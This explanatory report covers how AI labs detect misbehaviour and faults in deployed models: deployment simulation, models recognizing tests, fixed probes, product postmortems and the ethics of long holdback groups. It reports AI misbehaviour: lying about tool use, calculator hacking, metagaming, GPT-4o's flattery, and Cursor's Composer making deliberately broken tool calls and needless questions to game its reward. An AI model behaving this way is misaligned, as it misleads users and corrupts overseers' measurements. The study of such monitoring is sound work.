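OpenAI reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2 did about as well. Deployment Simulation beat this simpler forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

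| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, a change the simpler method can never predict. It also forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

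The eight wins out of 11 overstate how far developers can rely on a forecast, because developers don't know before a release which rates will change. If they had compared the forecasts with GPT-5.2's real rates, they would have expected eight kinds of misbehaviour to change by a factor of at least 1.5, but three of those moved in the opposite direction. Developers can predict direction better by also running the old model through the simulation and comparing the two simulated rates, because errors common to both then cancel. Williams and colleagues got 12 out of 13 directions right this way.

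To find the source of the errors, the team also simulated GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Any gap between the simulated and real rates must then come mainly from the simulation itself rather than from the choice of conversations. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves real users. OpenAI has since fixed that difference.

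Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't prove that either is right. The same graders produce both numbers, so neither includes lies they can't recognize. For many kinds of deception, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal its intent.

### Excluded traffic and inherited conversations

The sample is uniform only within the traffic OpenAI makes available for it. The team used conversations only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, business accounts, employees, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API (through which other companies' software uses the models). If the excluded traffic were 40% of the total and a failure were three times as common there, a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 would mean an overall rate of 18 per 100,000. The check after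 release can't reveal this difference because it has the same exclusions.

The older model also influences the prefixes, since it wrote all the earlier answers in them. For example, if the older model refused a request, the user may have reworded the request or moved on. A candidate model that would have complied then has to continue a conversation that it would never have produced. The simulation also leaves out the candidate's effect on users' later messages, because it generates only one answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

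Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, these inherited conversations mattered less than the faults in the simulation. But the two models are closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work for a model whose new abilities change what people ask for.

Outsiders can't sample OpenAI's traffic, so the team tried the method on 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. WildChat contains few such conversations.

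### Why real conversations rarely look like tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and decide whether each came from a test. They also searched its reasoning for *metagaming*, which means thinking about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
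|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or instructions to write a file called "solution.py". Real conversations seldom contain these signs because their authors weren't writing a test. Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying it out. The matching percentages show that simulated traffic lacks the usual signs, but they don't prove that a model could never tell it from real traffic.

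Agents are harder to simulate convincingly. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developers want to predict. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses instead, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 model then tried to identify the real run in pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the error rate was 11.6%.

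OpenAI later ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in this way. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a purpose-built test with a planted illegitimate shortcut, the rate of attempts to use the shortcut fell from 55.4% to zero. The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* contrasts these results and notes that minor flags in the simulation hardly changed. The two methods measure different behaviour, so both results can be right, but someone who saw only the purpose-built test would expect a much larger improvement in everyday work.

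### Fixed probes

Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Users may have changed what they asked, or OpenAI may have changed the system, for example by updating the model's standing instructions. A uniform sample of traffic can't separate these causes, because both affect it. A fixed probe can help separate them, because its input never changes.

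Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, probe a model by sending the letter "x" to an *endpoint*, an address at which a company serves the model, and requesting a single token in reply. About a quarter of the endpoints they checked also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because they depend on which other requests the server is handling and which hardware runs the model.

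The test therefore compares averages. For each token i, let āᵢ be its average log probability over N requests before a given time, and b̄ᵢ the average over N requests after it. With k tokens, the test statistic is

S = (1/k) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

If one token's average falls from −0.5 to −0.9 and another's rises from −2.0 to −1.6, S is 0.4. To test whether this is larger than chance would produce, the software pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two groups of N, and recalculates S, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the original. In laboratory tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training.

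Chauvin and colleagues probed 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and set a much stricter threshold. S had to exceed 1, which means that probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, and it had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 were at endpoints serving models with public weights, where users might expect more stability.

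None of the 37 has been confirmed. Two companies replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it probably made the probes miss small changes. Like other detectors that compare two moving windows, they could also miss a gradual change.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid that problem by comparing every new set of replies with the same baseline until they detect a change. Each set takes 800 short requests. Their system detected a switch to a different model immediately but took 18 rounds to detect a slight reduction in the randomness of the answers. The company Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier when the system raised an alarm.

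In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) test endpoints that don't reveal probabilities by searching for inputs on which two tokens tie for most likely. With the randomness setting at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these inputs it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If both tokens are equally likely, three replies to one input match by chance a quarter of the time, but the three replies match on all five of a set of such inputs only about once in 1,000 rounds. The team probed 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which the company had redirected requests to a different model.

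### Separating a changed model from changed users

A change in the replies to a fixed probe must come from the system, but a probe can't detect a change in users. If twice as many people start asking for medical advice, the model's reply to the probe "x" stays the same, even if the number of harmful answers doubles.

A probe also can't show whether a change is good or bad. New hardware can set off an alarm without making any answer worse. Probes can also miss faults. A router would probably send "x" to the fast model, so the probe would miss a fault in the reasoning model. If a fault affects one server in ten, about one probe in ten reaches a faulty server, and the averages move a tenth as much as they would if every server had the fault.

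Developers can combine the two methods by keeping a uniform sample of old prefixes and running them through the current system. Suppose a failure occurred in 20 of every 100,000 answers in June and in 50 in August. If August's system fails 30 times per 100,000 on June's prefixes, then changes to the system account for 10 of the extra 30 failures and changes in the conversations for the other 20. With 200,000 answers in each group, the counts would be 40 for June, 100 for August and 60 for August's system on June's prefixes, just enough to distinguish both effects from chance. Developers also have to use the same grader throughout, because a stricter one would record more failures.

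## What recent failures in language model products show

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published detailed accounts of failures in their products. The companies describe short randomized tests but don't mention keeping any group of users on an old version for months. Any judgement about what a random stream would have caught is therefore an inference, and the sample sizes below depend on assumed failure rates.

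### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

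The update did well in OpenAI's tests before launch, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that OpenAI compared several candidate versions in the A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

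Random assignment probably worked as intended here, since users may well have returned more often because of HH. But nobody had measured flattery, and a larger test with the same metrics would only have made OpenAI more confident about the launch. A uniform sample of the test users' conversations would probably have caught the problem, but only if someone had asked graders to look for flattery. If HH raised the share of flattering answers from 3% to 10%, graders could have detected the difference with about 200 random answers from each version.

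OpenAI replaced HH with GG, its version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. An A/B test of HH against GG can't reveal a fault that both share. To find such a fault, developers can run a much older model on the same sampled conversations, which doesn't require keeping any users on an old model.

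Developers need a holdback group to measure what a model does to people over time. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI can't tell from the sample how many of them would have had the same signs with a different model. If an update doubled the rate from 0.035% to 0.07%, a comparison of about 67,000 users in each group would probably detect it. Each group would be less than 0.01% of weekly users, though graders' mistakes would raise the number needed.

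A harmless case shows how a fault can build up over several versions. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which didn't look alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblins, on average about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

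The reward for the Nerdy style had favoured such words. Developers trained later models on earlier models' answers, which helped spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when they found the cause. Comparing a uniform sample with an older model's answers could have revealed the rise in November 2025, but OpenAI already knew about it then and lacked a reason to think it mattered.

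### Faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's language model Claude had two periods in which several faults overlapped. The table combines dates from McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Its last column is an inference about a small random group of users for whom Anthropic had frozen the model, the instructions and the app's settings, but not the servers, before the first fault.

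| Period | What went wrong | Would the frozen group have escaped it? |
|---|---|---|
| August 5 to September 4, 2025 | The router sent some requests to servers configured for much longer conversations | No |
| August 25 to September 2, 2025 | A wrong server setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters and coding errors into answers | No |
| August 25 to September 12, 2025 | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most likely next token | No |
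| March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent | Yes |
| March 26 to April 10, 2026 | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Yes |
| April 16 to April 20, 2026 | A new instruction to write less made Claude Code worse at programming | Yes |

The 2025 faults were hard to recognize because they affected different models and hardware and had different symptoms. The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine load balancing change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load balancing change.

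McAllister explains that Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic announced the first fixes on its status page in *Model output quality* (2025), where it thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Freezing the model for some users would not have helped, because their requests would have gone through the same router to the same servers. Both groups would have received equally bad answers, so comparing them would have shown almost no difference. To escape the faults, the frozen group would have needed its own servers running the old software. Even the compiler bug, which existed before August, would probably have stayed hidden on those servers, because they would have kept a December 2024 workaround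 that masked it and that Anthropic later removed.

A uniform traffic sample could have caught the routing error at its peak but probably not at the start. If misrouting raised the share of bad answers from 5% to 15%, the 0.8% of requests misrouted at the start would have raised the overall share to only 5.08%. Detecting that would have taken about 580,000 graded answers. At the peak, with 16% misrouted, the overall share would have been 6.6%, and about 1,500 graded answers would have been enough.

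Anthropic could have detected the error much sooner by grading answers from each type of server separately. About 140 answers from each type would be enough to distinguish failure rates of 5% and 15%, even if very few requests went to the wrong type. This assumes that the misrouted requests were otherwise typical, and that someone had thought to compare servers.

Simpler safeguards might have caught some of the faults without a random stream. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check individual pieces of code. A count of unexpected characters would probably have revealed the corrupted answers, and Anthropic has since added such a check to its release process. The compiler bug was harder to test for because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug's appearance even depended on whether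 debugging tools were on. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which would work like the fixed probes described above.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A frozen group would have been much more useful in 2026, because all three changes were in the product rather than the servers. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Neither staff use nor the company's evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

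Normal variation would have affected a frozen group too, so comparing that group with everyone else would have canceled it out. If the frozen group had been dissatisfied with 12% of its sessions in a difficult week and everyone else with 13%, about 8,000 sessions in the frozen group would probably have been enough to distinguish that difference from chance. The difference would also have changed around March 4 and March 26, so engineers would have known which releases to examine.

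Harm from the instruction to write less would have been harder to detect, because Anthropic added the instruction on April 16, the day it released the model Opus 4.7. A holdback would have measured only the combined effect of the two changes, so an improvement from the new model could have hidden the instruction's harm. To detect that harm, Anthropic would have needed another random group with the new model but without the instruction.

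Anthropic's internal tests of the instruction had shown no decline over several weeks. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. This method works without users but requires an evaluation sensitive to the fault.

Some users did their own monitoring. Maio's *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird* describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and turned the general complaint that the product had got worse into measurements. Such logs can show when a change happened, but without a frozen group for comparison, a user can't separate a change in the product from a change in their own work.

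### Why more versions make faults harder to find

Keeping a frozen version also makes a product more complicated. Two unrelated changes delayed Anthropic's search for the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions.

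OpenAI met a similar difficulty with Codex. In September 2025, more users began to complain, although the company saw no problem in its own use or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that engineers narrowed the search for a cause by removing more than 60 *feature flags* and planned to remove 80 more. These flags are switches that turn a change on for some users and off for others. Sixty on/off switches allow about a billion billion combinations, too many to test. A holdback group, however, requires some of these switches to stay in place for months.

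The team found no single large fault. One bug made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Users also had more complicated setups, and more sessions had grown so long that Codex had to continue from a summary of the conversation, which made it less accurate.

A frozen group could have helped separate those changes in use from changes in the system. If people in it had grown just as dissatisfied as everyone else, the most likely cause would have been something both groups shared, such as users' more complicated setups or the older hardware. The team instead trained models that used the hour, hardware and other details of each request to predict whether users returned. That analysis pointed to the older hardware, and evaluations supported the finding. The analysis alone would have been weak evidence, because people who send requests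 at busy times may reach different hardware and may also be less likely to return. Randomly assigning requests to hardware would remove that problem without keeping anyone on an old version of the product.

### Composer's five-hour updates

By early 2026, Cursor was retraining Composer, its code-editing model, on users' responses so often that a frozen version could have been dozens of versions behind within a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests the new version on a set of coding tasks and releases it if the results are good.

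In an A/B test, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13% and response times fell 10.3%. But Composer also learned two ways to get a better reward during training without doing better work.

- *Broken tool calls.* Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.
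- *Unnecessary questions.* Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling sharply, and it changed the reward.

The broken tool calls created the same kind of gap in the data as a lender's rejections, because the model's own behavior determined which failures its developers saw. A uniform sample of traffic that included broken calls would probably have revealed them. Cursor could notice the unnecessary questions without a random stream, because it could count edits in all its traffic.

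A small group kept on a frozen version would have helped Cursor detect slower changes. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 a week. If each version lowered the share of responses with edits by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 60%, detecting the difference between two successive versions would take nearly 4 million responses from each. After a week, the share would have fallen by 3.4 points, and detecting the difference from the frozen version would take only about 3,300 responses from each. Cursor would have to keep the frozen group's data out of training so that the group remained a separate check.

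Jackson and colleagues argue that a reward hack is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when it fails. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. In GPT-4o's case it did not, because users' ratings favoured flattery.

### Training data and checking data

Cursor has a good reason not to train on a random stream. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it for Tab, the company's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

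0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab should therefore suggest an edit only when p is above 25%. The same arithmetic helps explain Composer's unnecessary questions. With these rewards, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance earns −0.05 on average, so asking a question that earns 0 yields a higher expected reward, even if the user wanted the edit.

To improve Tab, Cursor uses the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ so that the average reward J rises fastest. For a code state s, an action a and a reward R, the formula is

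∇J(θ) = E[R(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)]

The gradient of log π points towards parameters that make the action more likely, so the update favours actions with high rewards. The average is correct only if the actions come from π, the model that Cursor is updating. Once Cursor changes the model, the old data come from a different π, so Cursor releases each new version and collects fresh data. For Tab, this takes an hour and a half to two hours.

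Reweighting the old data is unreliable for long answers because of the enormous weights described above. In their account of Composer, Jackson and colleagues also warn that training on data from older versions raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The published results suggest that the method works. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times the old number) and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

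Random data is still useful for checking a model, even though training needs adaptive data because it relies on data from the latest model. The cases used for checking must be selected independently of the model, and preferably graded on a measure that isn't part of the reward. Cursor could train on nearly all its traffic and still grade a uniform sample of finished tasks, for example by testing whether the code still worked a month later.

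### How A/B tests can favour retention

A company that never trains on user feedback can still push its models towards keeping users if it launches only the updates that do well on retention. Updates to a language model tend to have side effects. One might make answers more accurate, while another might make the model flatter people, add needless follow-up questions or hide its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor. Choosing updates by retention selects for all of these changes.

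A simple model shows how strong this selection could be. Each proposed update changes retention in two ways, through helpfulness and through habits such as flattery. The two effects are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 0.1 percentage points for helpfulness and 0.2 for the habits. If the company launches every update whose total effect is positive, the average launched update adds about 0.04 points through helpfulness and 0.14 through the habits. Four-fifths of the gain then comes from habits that nobody intended to promote, because their effects vary more and so more often determine whether an update launches. If the effects of helpfulness varied more, most of the gain would come from helpfulness instead.

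Each A/B test decides only whether to launch one update, which is a very weak signal compared with training on millions of responses. That is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests have shaped today's models much. But a company that tests many versions selects repeatedly, and its engineers learn which kinds of change pass. In the GPT-4o case, training on user ratings probably created most of the flattery, and the A/B tests then favoured the version that had it.

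Retention also partly reflects usefulness, since people return to a product that helps them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it doesn't judge success by time spent, though it does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it's improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

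A long-term holdback wouldn't reveal this kind of drift if the company judged the results by retention too. Users who got all the updates would return more often, and the company would count that as a success. To find out how much of the gain came from flattery, the company would have to grade random conversations from both groups or ask users later whether the advice had helped.

### What is known about labs' long-term holdbacks

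AI companies run randomized tests, but there is little public information about holdbacks that last for months. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was buying Statsig, the experimentation company whose advice on holdouts appeared earlier. *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that Statsig's A/B tests and feature flags were already central to how OpenAI released products. Raji, Statsig's founder, was to lead engineering for ChatGPT and Codex.

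OpenAI therefore has the tools and expertise for a long-term holdback. Statsig calls holdout tests essential for companies with mature experimentation programmes. But the announcement doesn't mention a holdback, and OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly that it keeps a group of ChatGPT users on an old version. It may still do so, since companies rarely publish details of their internal experiments.

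It is also unclear from the published accounts of Claude and Composer whether Anthropic or Cursor keeps long-term holdbacks. After the faults of 2026, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which a change runs for a while before wider release. These would give it more time to notice a fault, but they aren't long-term holdbacks. Cursor reports the results of an A/B test without saying whether any users stayed on the earlier model afterwards.

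Labs may also have practical reasons to avoid long holdbacks. A frozen news feed can run on the same servers as the new one, but an old language model needs its own copies in memory on expensive chips. A lab could check for faults in the answers much more cheaply by running the old model on a few thousand sampled conversations. It would still need a long holdback to learn how years of updates have changed its users' habits or mental health.

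## What is owed to the people in the stream

A holdback long enough to show how updates affect users' mental health would also leave some users without improvements for years. Other random streams burden people less. Someone in a random-action stream gets an action that is probably worse than the policy's choice, but often only once. Someone in a uniform traffic sample gets the same service as everyone else, but a grader may read the conversation, and the chance of that happening at least once grows over time. If a company grades 1,000 of its chatbot's 10 million daily requests, a user who sends 3,000 requests a year has a 26% chance that a grader reads at least one of them.

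### Film suggestions, loans, risk scores and minors

What an operator can justify depends mostly on how badly things can go for the people in the stream.

| Use | What could happen to someone in the stream | What seems defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Film suggestions | A wasted evening | Random suggestions and long holdbacks |
| Loan approvals | A debt the borrower can't repay | Random approvals of borderline applicants |
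| Clinical risk scores | A late diagnosis, or death | Holdbacks for some scores only |
| Protections for minors | Serious harm to a child | Neither random removal nor a long holdback |

A lender learns about repayment only from the loans it makes, so it needs random approvals and has no reason to reject applicants at random. Random approvals cost the lender money and can also hurt borrowers who default.

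The harm from withholding a clinical score varies widely. Chislett and colleagues compare SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland over the next year, with the Epic Sepsis Model, which reassesses hospital patients every 15 minutes. Family doctors consider a SPARRA score alongside much else they know, so withholding it probably does little immediate harm. A missed sepsis alert can be fatal, and Chislett and colleagues reject a holdback for the sepsis model even if patients consent.

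A holdback can be hardest to justify when the stakes are high, which is also when an inaccurate score is more dangerous and clean data would be most valuable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that some hospitals can't leave any patient without a score and must use one that is far from the best possible. Training on patients who had a score but no treatment doesn't solve the problem, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

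Withholding a protection from some minors to test it can cause harm without showing whether the protection works. Suppose a new protection halves the yearly rate of serious harm among a chatbot's 10 million teenage users, from two in 100,000 to one. A 1% holdback would lead to one extra case a year on average, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with any confidence. A reliable answer would require a holdback of about a million teenagers and lead to about ten extra cases a year.

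### Consent and the alternative to a stream

Online platforms that run A/B tests don't ask users for consent and rarely tell them about the test, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. The paper describes the risk as usually minimal but advises more care with sensitive topics. A long holdback is harder to defend than a short test because the company normally believes that the people held back are getting the worse version. Some long holdbacks are still easy to defend, such as Facebook's long-running no-ads group, whose members only miss advertisements. But even when random selection gives everyone the same chance of being held back, a year without an improvement can matter much more to a few people than to the rest. A redesign that saves most customers a few seconds may allow a blind customer to use the shop at all.

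Defenders of random streams reply that people also take risks when nobody runs an experiment. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes students to the same risk of worse teaching as a controlled experiment would. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pearson Education, which was criticized for randomly assigning schools to software with or without encouraging messages. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the experiment, the company might have relied on intuition and given every school the messages, which were the inferior version.

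This reply is most convincing when the people who bear the burden also benefit. A film viewer who sees a few random suggestions will use the improved recommender next month, but a woman in the pre-eclampsia holdback helps improve a score she may never need again.

Asking for consent would respect people's choices but could bias the data. According to Chislett and colleagues, UK law doesn't necessarily require consent to train a model on patients' records, and doctors don't need consent to use a score. Withholding a useful score is different, because it isn't in the patient's own interest and the patient might reasonably expect to have one. An operator could compromise by announcing the holdback and letting people opt out. If 3% opted out and had twice the risk of everyone else, the average risk among those who remained would be only 3% below the whole population's. If the operator instead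 relied on volunteers, and the 10% who volunteered had half the risk of the others, their average risk would be 47% below the population's.

### Equipoise

Medical researchers justify randomized trials partly by *equipoise*, uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Equipoise weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the true effects of a company's changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Before a test, a change is as likely to harm as to help. If a test with a standard error of 0.5 points then shows a gain of 1.2 points, the chance that the change helps rises to about 95%. If the test had four times as many users and showed the same gain, the chance would exceed 99.99%. The company could then no longer say that users held back from the change might be better off, at least on the measure it tested.

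After a successful short test, a company may still be uncertain about other measures or later effects. GPT-4o's flattering update did well in A/B tests, and Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to extra ads. A company can therefore have a good reason to continue a holdback, but it should be able to say what it still doesn't know. Once the long-term effect is clear too, it no longer has that reason.

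A holdback for retraining a risk score can't rely on equipoise in the same way. Chislett and colleagues argue that if the score has been proven to help, experts are not in equipoise, and if it doesn't help, doctors have no reason to use it. The holdback is meant to keep the score accurate for everyone, so its defenders have to argue that this benefit justifies a small, known disadvantage to some patients, which is harder than arguing that nobody knows who is worse off.

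### Do people object to experiments themselves?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to find out whether people object to a randomized comparison even when they accept both options. In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections with a safety checklist. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, printing the checklist on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and displaying it on posters scored 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored 2.74. In the four studies where the team coded participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or informed the people affected. Fewer than 1% made that complaint when the director imposed one option on everyone.

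Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people may object to one of the options rather than to the experiment. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to a dairy dessert and 30% to a peanut dessert, but 60% will object to being given one of the two at random. In Meyer and colleagues' studies, each person had rated only one choice, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated their less-liked option in seven of the nine scenarios. These estimates averaged 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 for the experiments.

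Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two options and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored below even the option each person liked less. Overall, 37% of participants rated the experiment below both options, and 24% called it inappropriate without objecting to either option. When participants ranked all three, 44% put the experiment last, but 37% put it first.

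Researchers have since disagreed about how general the aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies in which Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found the aversion only when they repeated an original study exactly. The other six studies changed the wording and questions and recruited more widely. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the team changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. They add that some of the team's measures did show the aversion.

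People may also choose an experiment even if they don't consider it the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked people in Germany about two untested ways to encourage low-income households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% judged an experiment the most morally appropriate choice, but 61% said they would choose one. When the decision could affect 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a separate group of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. Participants in these real decisions could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want the information. They were also choosing for other people.

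All these studies concern options that nobody knew to be inferior. They show that some opposition to random assignment is hard to explain by the options alone, but they don't show how people would feel about missing a proven improvement. Objections to that would be easier to justify.

Better explanations might help. The website Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which option is better and asking for their help. But *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* found patients less willing to join a trial when researchers told them about this uncertainty. A company also can't honestly give that explanation for withholding a change it knows is better.

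### Limits that protect participants

An operator can spread random actions across all users so that each gets only a few. If 100,000 readers each visit a news site 300 times a year and the site randomizes 1% of visits, each reader gets about three random articles a year. Randomizing every visit for 1% of readers would produce as many random visits but put the whole burden on 1,000 people. Spreading the visits also makes estimates more precise, because the data come from more people. But the operator then cannot learn how a long run of poor recommendations affects a reader.

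Some actions should never enter the random draw, such as giving a patient a drug they are allergic to. The stream then can't provide evidence about policies that would choose those actions. If the operator excludes whatever its own model rates as dangerous, the stream also can't show when those ratings are wrong. Independent experts should therefore decide which actions to exclude.

Rotating the holdback group limits how long any one person goes without improvements. But a group that changes every three months would have missed most of the effect of extra ads at Pandora. New members also bring habits from the version they had before.

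A stopping rule sets in advance how much harm, or how clear an answer, will end the holdback. Checking the results often requires a sequential test, which needs more data. Stopping when the results look especially bad also tends to exaggerate the estimate of harm. Even a good rule does little to protect people from harms that are too rare or too slow to show up in the group.

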